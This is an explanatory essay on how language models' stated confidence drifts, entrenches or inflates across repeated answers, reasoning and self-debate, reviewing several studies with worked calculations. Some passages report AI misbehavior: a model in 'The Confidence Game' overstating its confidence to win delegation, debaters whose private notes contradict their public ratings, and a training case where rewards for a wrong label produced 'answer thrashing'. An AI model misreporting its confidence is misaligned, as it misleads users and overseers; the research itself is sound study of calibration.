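Kim and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the early drift. In the simpler one, answer seeding, they ask the model the question directly in separate conversations, then put one or five of the resulting answers at the top of the list before the model continues it. They collect new seed answers for each run.

The other remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. The self-consistency loss is

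$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = E_{k_1 < k_2}\left[-\sum_a \hat p^{(k_2)}(a)\,\log \hat p^{(k_1)}(a)\right],$$

where the hats mark estimates from simulated lists. Training treats the later distribution, $\hat p^{(k_2)}$, as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. For a given target, the loss is lowest when the two are equal, and the excess above that minimum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence is $\varepsilon$, no option's probability can differ between the two distributions by more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. In the three-option example, the divergence is about 0.009, which limits the difference to 0.067, and the largest actual difference was 0.06.

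The loss never uses the correct answer, so a model that wrote "a" on every line of every list would get the lowest possible loss. Fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA questions reduced drift substantially on all three test sets, including two that training hadn't used. Drift was lowest when Kim and colleagues combined fine-tuning with seeding.

The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent, with expected calibration error (ECE) in brackets. ARC is a set of four-option questions chosen so that simple word matching fails, and TinyMMLU is a set of 100 questions selected from MMLU.

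| Method | TinyMMLU | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 61.2 (0.246) | 80.5 (0.125) | 78.0 (0.107) |
| List, no seeds | 46.0 (0.176) | 62.6 (0.162) | 50.0 (0.127) |
| List, one seed | 59.2 (0.154) | 77.8 (0.170) | 74.0 (0.152) |
| List, five seeds | 61.2 (0.128) | 80.7 (0.126) | 78.0 (0.197) |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 62.3 (0.123) | 81.5 (0.194) | 78.0 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2 (0.157) | 80.5 (0.085) | 77.0 (0.067) |

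Without seeds, the distribution the model settles into is much less accurate than its answer to a direct question, by 15 points on TinyMMLU and 28 on CommonsenseQA. Five seeds bring accuracy back to the direct-question level but not clearly above it, since differences of a point or two mean little with 100 to 200 questions per set. A larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B, had the same problem, scoring 56.0% on CommonsenseQA without seeds and 75.2% with five.

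Calibration didn't always improve as drift fell. On CommonsenseQA, adding seeds to the original model reduced drift and restored accuracy, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.127 to 0.197. On TinyMMLU, OLMo-3-7B had its lowest ECE, 0.094, with lists without seeds, but its accuracy there was only 44.0%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that internal consistency doesn't make a model well calibrated.

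Log loss, which heavily penalizes near-certainty in a wrong answer, improved far more. On TinyMMLU it fell from 5.49 for the direct question to 1.07 for lists with five seeds. Llama-3.1-8B gives very extreme probabilities when asked directly, and the averages over many lists are less extreme. Dividing the token scores by a constant, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma, also makes probabilities less extreme and might achieve much of the same gain at far lower cost. (The Brier scores are hard to use for OLMo-3-7B on CommonsenseQA. In four of six rows they equal the AUC to the last printed digit, which is probably a copying error.)

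Kim and colleagues compared the original and fine-tuned models using different measures. For the original model, they counted letters over long lists, while for the fine-tuned model they used the probabilities of the first letter after the seeds. They also give no accuracy for the fine-tuned model without seeds, which is the most important case because fine-tuning was meant to make both seeds and long lists unnecessary.

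### A true belief or an echo

Kim and colleagues interpret the leveling-off as a sign that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can access only after the burn-in. Alternatively, the model may learn to imitate its own recent answers, and its probabilities would then settle because each new letter changes the list less as the list grows.

Zero drift can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose one model picks option a with probability 0.6 on every line, whatever the list contains, while another picks a with probability 0.6 on the first line and then always repeats its first answer. Neither has any drift from any point in the list, but the probability of starting with two a's is 0.36 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that the martingale condition alone doesn't determine the joint probability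 of several future outcomes. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) likewise distinguishes being a martingale under one's own predictions from being Bayesian under a single prior.

The accuracy figures are more informative, and they support imitation. On TinyMMLU, lists with and without seeds end up 15 points apart in accuracy. If the burn-in only delayed access to a fixed belief, both should end up at the same distribution. The seeds' direct contribution to the count can't explain the gap, because five seeds would be only 5% of a list of 100 letters. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding leaves the average long-run belief unchanged. That would follow if the seeds came from the same prompt as the list, but they come from the direct question.

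A pure imitator would draw each new letter in proportion to the letters already in the list. If the seeds are a, a, a, b and c, the probability of drawing a is 3/5. It becomes 4/6 after another a and 3/6 after any other letter, so the average is still 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, and the imitator has no drift. Averaged over many sets of seeds, its distribution equals the direct-question distribution, so it would have the same accuracy without using the question at all. Llama-3.1-8B with five seeds came within 0.2 points of its direct-question accuracy on all three sets, a result that pure imitation could also produce.

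The best reply is that the unusual prompt causes the low accuracy without seeds. Language models are poor at drawing random samples on request. When *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on standard probability distributions, the median model passed 7% of the tests when it wrote its numbers in one list, and ten of the models passed none when each number came from a separate request. Llama-3.1-8B may have a sound belief about the answer but be unable to turn it into a list of random letters until it sees examples. This is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a long enough list reveals the true belief by itself.

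A better test would use seeds that misrepresent the model's belief. If the belief is real and stable, the model's later answers should eventually return to it, whereas a model that is only imitating the seeds would stay near them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) comes close to this. It put wrong answers, picked at random from the options, into the contexts of seven open-weight models working on graduate-level science questions. When the models then got a question wrong, they often repeated one of these answers. Models also became more confident after seeing answers in the context, even incorrect ones. As mistakes in the context increased, a model's original accuracy on a question generally became less predictive of its later accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in long tasks. Models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, and larger models were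 no less prone to this.

But models don't always repeat their earlier answers. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from 2024 the same questions 30 times in one conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but used all ten digits about equally when its earlier choices were in the context. It also varied its answers to hard factual questions, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, where avoiding repeats makes less sense than it does for random digits. For these hard questions, the share of its most common answer fell from 0.68 in separate conversations to 0.39 in a single one, while its answers to easy questions hardly changed.

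Vo and colleagues suggest that the model reconsiders its answer when it gets more turns. But each repetition also came as a new user message, which may imply that the previous answer was wrong. In Kim and colleagues' lists, no user message comes between answers, so the model has less reason to switch. Either way, a developer who measured confidence by sampling agreement would get 0.68 or 0.39 for GPT-4o's top answer to a typical hard question, depending only on whether the model could see its previous answers.

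## Reasoning for longer

Kim and colleagues had their model write only letters, so nothing it worked out between repeated answers could have caused its probabilities to drift. Written reasoning can give a model good reason to change its confidence. For example, a model that is unsure whether 2021 is prime can become confident that it isn't after finding that 43 × 47 = 2021.

The test for reasoning is therefore the martingale property, which allows confidence to change but not in a predictable direction.

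### Where the final number comes from

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied how stated confidence depends on the amount of reasoning before it. They used DeepSeek R1-32B, a version of the open-weight model Qwen-32B that DeepSeek trained to reason in writing. Almost all of their 270 questions were factual or mathematical. If the model began to end its reasoning early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. At the reasoning limit, the software stopped the reasoning, and the model gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

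The comparison measure was semantic entropy, which is related to sampling agreement. The model answers a question ten times without reasoning, and another model groups the answers by meaning. Entropy is low if most answers fall into one group and high if they are spread over many. The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

| Method | All questions | Factual | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
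| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 39% (0.56) | 51% (0.66) | 27% (0.59) |
| Stated confidence, about 200 tokens | 55% (0.72) | 53% (0.84) | 56% (0.73) |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 37% (0.88) | 47% (0.89) | 25% (0.86) |

On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning barely improved the model's answers, but its confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With up to 500 tokens, across all questions, mean confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Accuracy was then 63% and overall mean confidence about 89%, so the model was still overconfident by about 26 percentage points.

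Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no ready-made measure of its uncertainty to report. On their account, the confidence it states is largely a summary of the alternatives that came up in the reasoning. If the text goes from Cambridge to London and back to Cambridge, the model has in effect sampled its own answers, and their disagreement is now in the text it conditions on.

To test this, they gave the reasoning text to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers in it and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. When the reasoning was about 3,400 tokens long, the entropy of that prediction had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting wrong answers, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

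This is good evidence that the text contains much of the useful information, but the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so GPT-4o-mini's number was about as useful as DeepSeek's without closely matching it. GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions without the text. DeepSeek was also prompted to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so the text contained remarks like "My confidence is high". GPT-4o-mini could have based its score on such remarks without weighing the alternatives.

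I also don't think the experiment shows that the model has no hidden measure of confidence. Its AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without any reasoning is poor but better than chance. DeepSeek trained this model to reason first, so asking for an immediate answer may make its confidence reports unusually poor. The added "Wait," could also have an effect, since it may imply an error in the reasoning so far. But it can't just have lowered confidence uniformly, because that would have left AUROC unchanged.

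### The Martingale Score

Podolak and Verma measured whether confidence became more useful. He and colleagues asked whether its movement was predictable. Their Martingale Score comes from fitting a straight line to many pairs of beliefs. If $b$ is the earlier belief and $\Delta b$ is the later belief minus the earlier one, the line is

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the line doesn't explain. The score $M$ is the estimated slope,

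$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \bar b)}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}.$$

Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in three claims and ends with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The changes are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The numerator is 0.02 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.04, the denominator is 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the score is 0.5. The beliefs that started at 0.3 and 0.7 each moved further from 0.5, by half their original distance from it. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment.

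If the martingale property holds, the average change is zero at every starting belief, so the line is flat and the score should be close to zero. But the score can also be zero when the property fails. For example, if every belief rises by 0.1, the slope is zero even though the direction of the change is predictable.

A positive slope also doesn't always mean entrenchment, because entrenchment depends on where the line crosses zero as well. With a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of −0.1, a belief of 0.7 falls by 0.03 and a belief of 0.3 falls by 0.07. The model's confidence is falling across the board, even in the claims it favored, yet its score is positive. The main table in He and colleagues' paper gives only the slopes.

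### Six models and three kinds of question

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. All of these were old by late 2026. The questions came from three sources:

- Metaculus and Polymarket, where people forecast events, with questions that resolved after the models' training data ended.
- r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them.
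- OpenReview, with submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR, which the model had to accept or reject on the basis of the abstract and reviews.

The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They had no system prompt, a system prompt urging them to consider that they might be wrong, or a system prompt telling them to argue only for their existing belief. For chain-of-thought reasoning, the six models, three sources and three prompt conditions make 54 setups.

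A judge model, GPT-4o, read each question with the reasoning and assigned a probability after every step, so the models didn't state their own confidence. In chain-of-thought, a step is a paragraph. The scores measure the slope per step.

Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive, 48 of them significantly so. He et al. report average scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The paper review average seems to use absolute values. All three negative scores were in paper review, and if their signs are kept, the published paper review scores average 0.057.

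These slopes imply small changes at each step. If the line crosses zero at 0.5, a forecast of 0.7 rises by less than 0.01 per paragraph, and a ChangeMyView opinion at 0.7 rises by about 0.02. But the changes compound, so ten steps at a slope of 0.037 multiply the distance from 0.5 by $1.037^{10}$, or about 1.44, which raises 0.7 to 0.79. Ten steps at 0.103 would raise 0.7 above 1, so a slope that large can't persist for ten steps from that starting point.

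Telling the model to be critical hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the prompt to argue for its existing belief. A further analysis separated the effects of prompts, models, sources and reasoning methods. It found a clear effect from the prompt to argue for the existing belief, but still no significant difference from the critical prompt. DeepSeek R1 was noticeably less prone to entrenchment than the other models.

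The same analysis found that debate reduced entrenchment, but the published scores suggest that this depends on the kind of question. They average −0.010 for debates on forecasts, 0.072 on ChangeMyView and 0.143 on papers, so in paper review the slope was steeper in debate than in ordinary reasoning. Steps in a debate may be longer than paragraphs, which makes the comparison rough. (Rising confidence in debates is a separate finding, from models that stated their confidence themselves.)

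### Does entrenchment make forecasts worse?

He and colleagues compared the absolute value of each setup's Martingale Score with its Brier score and found that setups whose confidence changed more predictably were less accurate. For chain-of-thought forecasts, the fitted Brier score was slightly below 0.25 when the Martingale Score was zero, and above 0.25 when it was 0.04. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so these forecasts were at best slightly better than that. The relation remained when they controlled for the model, prompt, source and reasoning method. They note that they didn't establish it for paper review, and ChangeMyView has no right answers to check against.

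They describe the relation as causal, which goes beyond the evidence. Suppose a starting belief $p$ is calibrated and the reasoning adds no information, only stretching the belief away from the middle to $p + \beta(p - 0.5)$. The expected Brier score then rises by

$$\beta^2 \, E\left[(p-0.5)^2\right].$$

If beliefs are typically 0.2 from the middle, the expectation is 0.04. A single step with a slope of 0.04 would then add 0.00006 to the Brier score. Ten steps, which compound to a total slope of 0.48, would add about 0.009. Stretching alone can therefore explain only small differences in accuracy. Larger differences would need another cause, such as reasoning that is both one-sided and poor.

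Reasoning wasn't useless either. On average, it moved beliefs slightly toward the truth, even though the direction was partly predictable.

### Whose belief does the judge report?

The Martingale Score can only be as reliable as the judge's probabilities, so He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of other judges. The correlation was 0.78 with DeepSeek V3, across almost 25,000 ratings, and about 0.75 with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlations with two people, who each rated about 20 problems, were 0.88 and 0.72.

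That is fairly good agreement about how likely each claim looked. But the score depends on changes between steps, and two judges can agree that one claim is likely and another unlikely while disagreeing about whether each paragraph made a claim look more or less likely.

A more serious problem is that the judge, GPT-4o, was told to report its own belief as an independent observer, first before reading any of the steps and then after each one. The probabilities therefore measure how the reasoning changes GPT-4o's belief. If the model being tested repeats one argument in four paragraphs and GPT-4o counts it as four arguments, the score will be positive even if the tested model's confidence never changed. GPT-4o also received the whole text at once, so the ending could have influenced the early probabilities.

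This might explain why all three negative scores came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, where entrenchment should have been strongest. Suppose a model argued for accepting every paper, and the judge always ended at 0.8. A starting value of 0.3 would rise by 0.5, and one of 0.7 would rise by 0.1, so the slope would be −1, a strongly negative score, even though the reasoning was completely one-sided.

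### Scatter pushes the slope down

Random error in a model's reports also affects the score, even with a perfect choice of judge. Suppose the model's true belief in each claim doesn't change, but every report of it includes a random error. After an unusually high report, the next one will usually be lower, and after an unusually low report, the next one will usually be higher.

Let true beliefs vary across claims with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and let the errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$. The change between reports is the second error minus the first. If the errors are independent, the covariance of this change with the first report is $-\sigma_e^2$, so

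$$M = -\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With a true variance of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.01, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. In a set that averages 0.5, a first report of 0.8 would be followed by 0.74 on average. The model would appear less confident even though it has learned nothing and its beliefs haven't changed.

Scatter can therefore hide entrenchment. If true beliefs also move away from their average by a fraction $\gamma$ of their distance from it, the slope becomes

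$$M = \frac{\gamma\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

In the example, the two effects cancel exactly when $\gamma$ is 0.25. The score would then be zero, even though a belief 0.2 above average would move a further 0.05 away, which is strong entrenchment.

Independent errors could easily cancel an effect as small as the 0.037 for forecasting. If the true variance is again 0.04, errors with a standard deviation of just under 4 percentage points would be enough. In Jhang's repeat test, the standard deviation of the reports was 5 to 7 points for the two small models and about 1.6 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

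The scores in He et al. are probably less affected by this, because GPT-4o gave all its probabilities for a text in one reply, so its errors at neighboring steps were presumably similar and largely canceled out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between successive errors, the noise term shrinks from $\sigma_e^2$ to $(1-\rho)\sigma_e^2$. The correlation of 0.78 between GPT-4o's and DeepSeek V3's ratings would imply that 22% of the variance in ratings is noise, if all their disagreement were random and equally large for both models. In that case, with $\rho = 0.9$, noise would lower the slope by 0.022, and a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.076. These inputs are guesses, but they show that the published scores could understate entrenchment considerably.

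One remedy is to collect two independent reports, A and B, before the reasoning and one report afterwards. The change is the later report minus A. Dividing the covariance of this change with B by the covariance of A with B removes the bias, because the error in B is unrelated to the error in A.

### A cautious start can look like entrenchment

A positive score can also occur when the reasoning is sound, if the model started out too cautious. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.6 to each of 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and 0.4 to each of another 100, of which 20 are true. If it then reasons flawlessly and correctly determines, with certainty, whether each claim is true, its average belief rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first group and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second. The slope is (0.2 + 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.4), or 2.

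An overconfident start makes the slope negative instead. If the model gives 0.9 to claims that are true 70% of the time and 0.1 to claims that are true 30% of the time, flawless reasoning brings the averages to 0.7 and 0.3, and the slope is −0.5. In both cases the model's initial confidence was miscalibrated, and the reasoning corrected it.

In chain-of-thought text, a model often sets out considerations on both sides before arguing for its conclusion, so a judge who follows along may start near the middle of the confidence scale and move steadily toward one end. The order of presentation alone would then produce a positive slope.

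Accuracy can help distinguish these explanations. Later beliefs should have a better Brier score than earlier ones if reasoning corrected the model's excess caution, and a worse one if reasoning made it unjustifiably confident. He and colleagues' forecasting results are mixed, since beliefs moved slightly toward the truth overall but setups with more predictable changes had worse Brier scores. This check isn't possible on ChangeMyView, where the average slope was highest.

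### Movement and uncertainty

A second test, from economics, looks at the whole path of a belief. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting somewhere. Their working paper of the same title, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), gives the details used here. For a belief $p_t$ at time $t$, they define

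$$\text{movement} = \sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{uncertainty} = p_t(1-p_t).$$

Uncertainty is 0.25 when the belief is one half and zero when it is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, take a single step from $p$ to $p'$. A little algebra gives

$$(p'-p)^2 - \left[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\right] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

At the time of the step, $p$ is known and the expected value of $p'$ is $p$, so the right side averages to zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole path.

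Suppose a belief goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5. Each of the four changes has a square of 0.04, so the movement is 0.16. Uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so the four changes produced no reduction.

This looks bad, but a perfect Bayesian can do the same. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and the reasoner receives four independent clues, each of which points the right way 70% of the time. One favorable clue raises the belief to 0.7, and one unfavorable clue after that brings it back to 0.5. About 18% of the time, the clues come in an order that produces a movement of 0.16 with no reduction in uncertainty. The equality holds only on average, as Augenblick and Rabin show with two clues that are each right 75% of the time:

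| Path of the belief | Probability | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25, then back to 0.5 | 3/8 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, or 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.1 | 5/8 | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A single path is evidence that a reasoner is irrational only if its movement is extremely high. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a Bayesian starting at 0.5, movement exceeds about 2.07 no more than 5% of the time. A belief would have to swing between 0.5 and 0.7 more than 50 times to exceed that. Low movement in a single path is not evidence of irrationality, because a belief that goes from 0.5 to 1 in many tiny steps has almost no movement and may still be rational.

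A researcher would average movement minus reduction over many paths and test whether the result differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest collecting enough paths for a total movement of at least 3, which takes 19 paths at 0.16 per path. They also report the ratio of movement to reduction. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justifies. In their data, the ratio was about 1.2 for over 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events and close to 1 for a large sports betting market.

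### What the second test adds

Excess movement occurs when beliefs tend to return toward 0.5. Entrenched beliefs move away from 0.5, so they produce too little movement for the certainty they gain. When earlier beliefs average 0.5, the expected excess movement per step is $-2M\operatorname{Var}(b)$, where $M$ is the slope from the first test, so the two tests contain the same information.

They therefore share a weakness: a model with both scatter and entrenchment can pass, because scatter makes it look too changeable and entrenchment makes it look too settled. Independent errors with variance $\sigma_e^2$ add $2\sigma_e^2$ to the excess movement at each step. In the earlier example, with a noise variance of 0.01 and a slope of −0.2, both formulas give an excess of 0.02. Rounding matters less, at least in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, where rounding to the nearest 5% changed the ratio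 by at most 5%.

The movement test works better than He and colleagues' slope when the starting beliefs all lean the same way. If every belief starts at 0.8 and rises to 0.9, the slope is undefined because the starting beliefs don't vary, but the movement test finds 0.01 of movement and 0.07 of reduction, a clear deficit of movement. However, the test can't detect a problem in a step that starts at exactly 0.5, because $2p-1$ is then zero. A model that always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass. A model that ignored all evidence would also pass, because its movement and reduction would both be zero.

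Nobody seems to have applied this test to language models' forecasts. The nearest work, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), compares changes in models' forecasts with changes in human crowds' forecasts as news arrives. This can detect a model that fails to update on news, which the movement test can't. But it uses the crowd's changes as the standard for rational updating, and the individual forecasters Augenblick and Rabin studied changed their forecasts too much. Averaging over many people should remove part of that excess, though not any overreaction they share.

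To apply the movement test to reasoning, an experimenter could fix one claim per question and ask the model how probable that claim is after each paragraph of reasoning. Each request would go in a separate copy of the conversation, so that earlier reports don't influence later ones. Asking twice at each point would give an estimate of the scatter to subtract from the measured movement.

### Answer thrashing

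Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes an extreme case of back-and-forth reasoning. During training, the model sometimes switched repeatedly between two answers to a problem, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the card's example, the model calculates the area of a triangle as 24 several times, but keeps writing that the answer is 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident" and suggests that a demon has possessed it, then calculates 24 once more but gives 48 as its final answer.

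The correct answer is 24, but the training data listed 48, so the model had received higher rewards for the wrong answer. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with such errors. When it analyzed the model's internal activity, it traced the 48 to a feature that makes the model more likely to write "48". That feature was already active while the model read the problem. The model had apparently memorized 48 but was calculating 24. Anthropic had seen similar behavior in Claude Opus 4.5. It didn't observe this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

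The transcript contains no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence changed during thrashing. If each switch was between near certainty in 24 and near certainty in 48, it would add almost 1 to the movement, and three or four switches would be more than a Bayesian could plausibly produce. But the model's comments suggest that it may have treated 24 as correct throughout and failed to write it. A judge who inferred the model's belief from the last answer it wrote would record large swings, while one who followed the calculation might record almost none.

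## Debating a copy of itself

When a model reasons alone, a predictable rise in its confidence may only mean that it started out too cautious. A debate with exactly one winner removes that ambiguity, because the two sides' stated probabilities of winning should average 50% across many debates, from the first speech to the last.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran this test on ten models that were all old by late 2026, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and QwQ-32B.

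### How the debates worked

The models debated policy motions, each arguing a side that the researchers had assigned. Each debate had three rounds (opening, rebuttal and closing), and in each round both sides wrote their speeches at the same time. A model therefore had only the motion and its assigned side when it wrote its opening. In later rounds, it could also read the opponent's speeches from earlier rounds.

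After each of its speeches, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. This rating is about the verdict rather than the motion, so a model could consistently think that a policy is bad and that its own speeches for the policy will probably win.

In the first 60 debates, different models faced each other. In further experiments, each model debated a copy of itself. In one version of these experiments, the model was told that its opponent was equally capable, and in another it was told that its chance of winning was exactly 50%.

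### The sum-to-one test

If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two sides' probabilities of winning, the excess is

$$e = p_A + p_B - 1.$$

Suppose both sides report 0.75. Their confidences sum to 1.5, which exceeds 1 by 0.5, so on average each side is too high by 0.25, whoever wins. The Brier score doesn't depend on the winner either. The winner's error is 0.25 and the loser's is 0.75, so the score is (0.0625 + 0.5625)/2, or about 0.31. If both had reported 0.5, it would have been 0.25.

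Rational debaters can produce an excess in a single debate because they have different information. Suppose every opening speech is either strong or weak, with equal probability. A strong speech always beats a weak one, and when the speeches are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A debater who has just written a strong opening and hasn't seen the other one should put its chance of winning at 0.75. If both openings are strong, both debaters will rationally say 0.75. Both openings will be weak just as often, and then both debaters will say 0.25, so the average excess across debates is zero.

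However much private information they have, calibrated debaters can both claim at least a 75% chance of winning in no more than a third of debates. Suppose they make a total of $n$ claims of 75% or more in 100 debates. At least three-quarters of those claims must be correct, and only 100 can be, because each debate has one winner. So $n$ can't exceed 133, and at most a quarter of the claims, or 33, can be false. Whenever both sides make such a claim in the same debate, exactly one of the claims is false, so this can happen in at most 33 of the 100 debates.

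Identical copies should each state a confidence of winning near 50% on average, but individual debates may differ because one side of the motion is easier to argue or because the model argues it better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models persuade better when their assigned side matches what they already believed. If these advantages give the side in favor a 60% chance of winning, the copy arguing against should state 40%, so the two still sum to 100%.

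Debaters can pass the test without being able to predict who will win. Two who always report 0.5 pass, and so do two who report 0.9 and 0.1 in every debate, even if the verdicts are random. The test also can't show which of the two debaters is overconfident. It does handle random scatter well, because scatter alone leaves the average excess at zero. The two reports in a debate are related, so a researcher should calculate one excess per debate and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of those values, rather than treat 60 debates as 120 independent reports.

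### Confidence rose on both sides

The table gives the average ratings. The average excess is twice the average rating, minus 1.

| Debaters | Rating after opening | Rating after closing | Excess after opening | Excess after closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Identical copies, told 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.00 | 0.14 |

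In the debates between different models, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more in 61.7% of cases, almost twice the highest rate calibrated debaters could reach. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to be this likely to win, but that is too strong for a single debate, because each side has written a speech that the other hasn't read.

A model might be confident against other models because it thinks it is better than most of them, and some models would be right. That can't explain confidence against an identical copy when the prompt says the opponent is equally capable. Starting confidence was lower in these debates, at 64.1% compared with 72.9% in debates between different models, but it then rose by 11.1 points, about as much as it did between different models.

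Telling the models that their chance was 50% removed the excess confidence from their first ratings, perhaps because they repeated the number in the prompt. But their average rating still rose by 7.1 points over the next two rounds, almost two-thirds of the rise without that instruction. A developer who checked only the first rating would have concluded that the instruction had solved the problem.

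### Opponents' arguments are new information

An obvious objection is that debaters learn something in every round, because they read new arguments and find out how well they can answer them. A model shouldn't stay at 50% regardless of what it reads, and it can reasonably end at 80% after a weak rebuttal from its opponent.

That is right for one debater, but the same weak rebuttal should make the opponent less confident. Only one of them can win, so if both start at 0.5 and the exchange justifies 0.8 for the first side, the second should be at 0.2.

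The unseen speech complicates this a little, as it did in the opening round. A debater that has just written an excellent closing speech may reasonably become more confident before its opponent has seen the speech. But other closing speeches will turn out worse than the debater expected, and by the martingale property these surprises average out. If the average rating was 50% before the closing speeches, it should still be 50% after them.

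The models may not account for the reply that is still to come. Each time a model rates its confidence, its context includes its own latest speech but not the opponent's reply, so its case may look stronger than it will to a judge who reads the whole debate. This could well explain part of the high ratings. It explains the rise less convincingly, because the opening speech has no reply at the first rating either, so the effect would have to grow from round to round. Asking for one more rating after the debaters have exchanged closing speeches would show how much of the final overconfidence comes from the missing reply.

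Cautious starting beliefs can't explain the rise either, since the average started at or above the correct value of 50% in every version.

### Is the model only playing an advocate?

Each model had instructions to argue for one side, and a good advocate sounds sure of winning, so the confidence rating might be part of the performance. The model's own speeches might also raise its confidence. By the last round, the context contains three of them, and showing a model its own earlier answer raises its confidence even when nobody has asked it to persuade anyone. Under both explanations, confidence should rise on both sides at once.

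Keeping the ratings private removes one motive for bluffing, namely to impress the opponent. It doesn't guarantee an honest estimate. Prasad and Nguyen asked for the rating as a bet, and the payoffs they describe don't reward honest probabilities. To see why payoffs matter, take a simple even-money bet in which a winner gains its stake and a loser forfeits it. With stake $b$ and a probability of winning $p$, the expected gain is

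$$pb - (1-p)b = (2p-1)b.$$

A debater who thinks its chance of winning is 51% should stake everything, while at exactly 50% every stake is equally good. A stake of 75 therefore wouldn't mean that the debater believes its chance is 75%. A payoff based on the Brier score fixes this, because a debater gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

Models do respond to such incentives. *The Confidence Game (2026)* told a model its true probability of success on a task and let it choose what to report to a user, who would then decide whether to delegate the task to it. Its misreports were mostly overstatements. In 75 of 100 settings, it reported high confidence at least half the time when its true confidence was low. It couldn't have been mistaken about its chances, since the prompt stated them. Prasad and Nguyen also found that models' private notes sometimes disagreed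 with their public ratings, so at least some ratings probably did not simply report what the model had worked out.

Confidence rose less when Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters to consider how they might lose. Models can also be overconfident in debates where they aren't assigned a side. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 discussed questions about cause and effect, and each could switch to the other's answer. Models that defended their answer against criticism didn't lower their confidence in it, and models that switched often became more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one. Some of this confidence is reasonable, because a model that keeps its answer has usually found the criticism weak, and agreement with a second model is evidence for an answer if the two make different mistakes. In 577 cases, the discussion corrected a first speaker that had been over 90%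 confident in a wrong answer. The sum-to-one test doesn't apply when both models can agree, so these results can't show how much of the extra confidence was unjustified.

Advocacy can't fully explain why a model's confidence doesn't respond to opposing arguments, because judges, which have no side to defend, can fail in a similar way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had models read debates and decide which statement was correct. In one condition, the accuracy of the judge model Gemma fell from 61.5% to 28.4% after the debate, while its average confidence rose from 93.8% to 94.3%.

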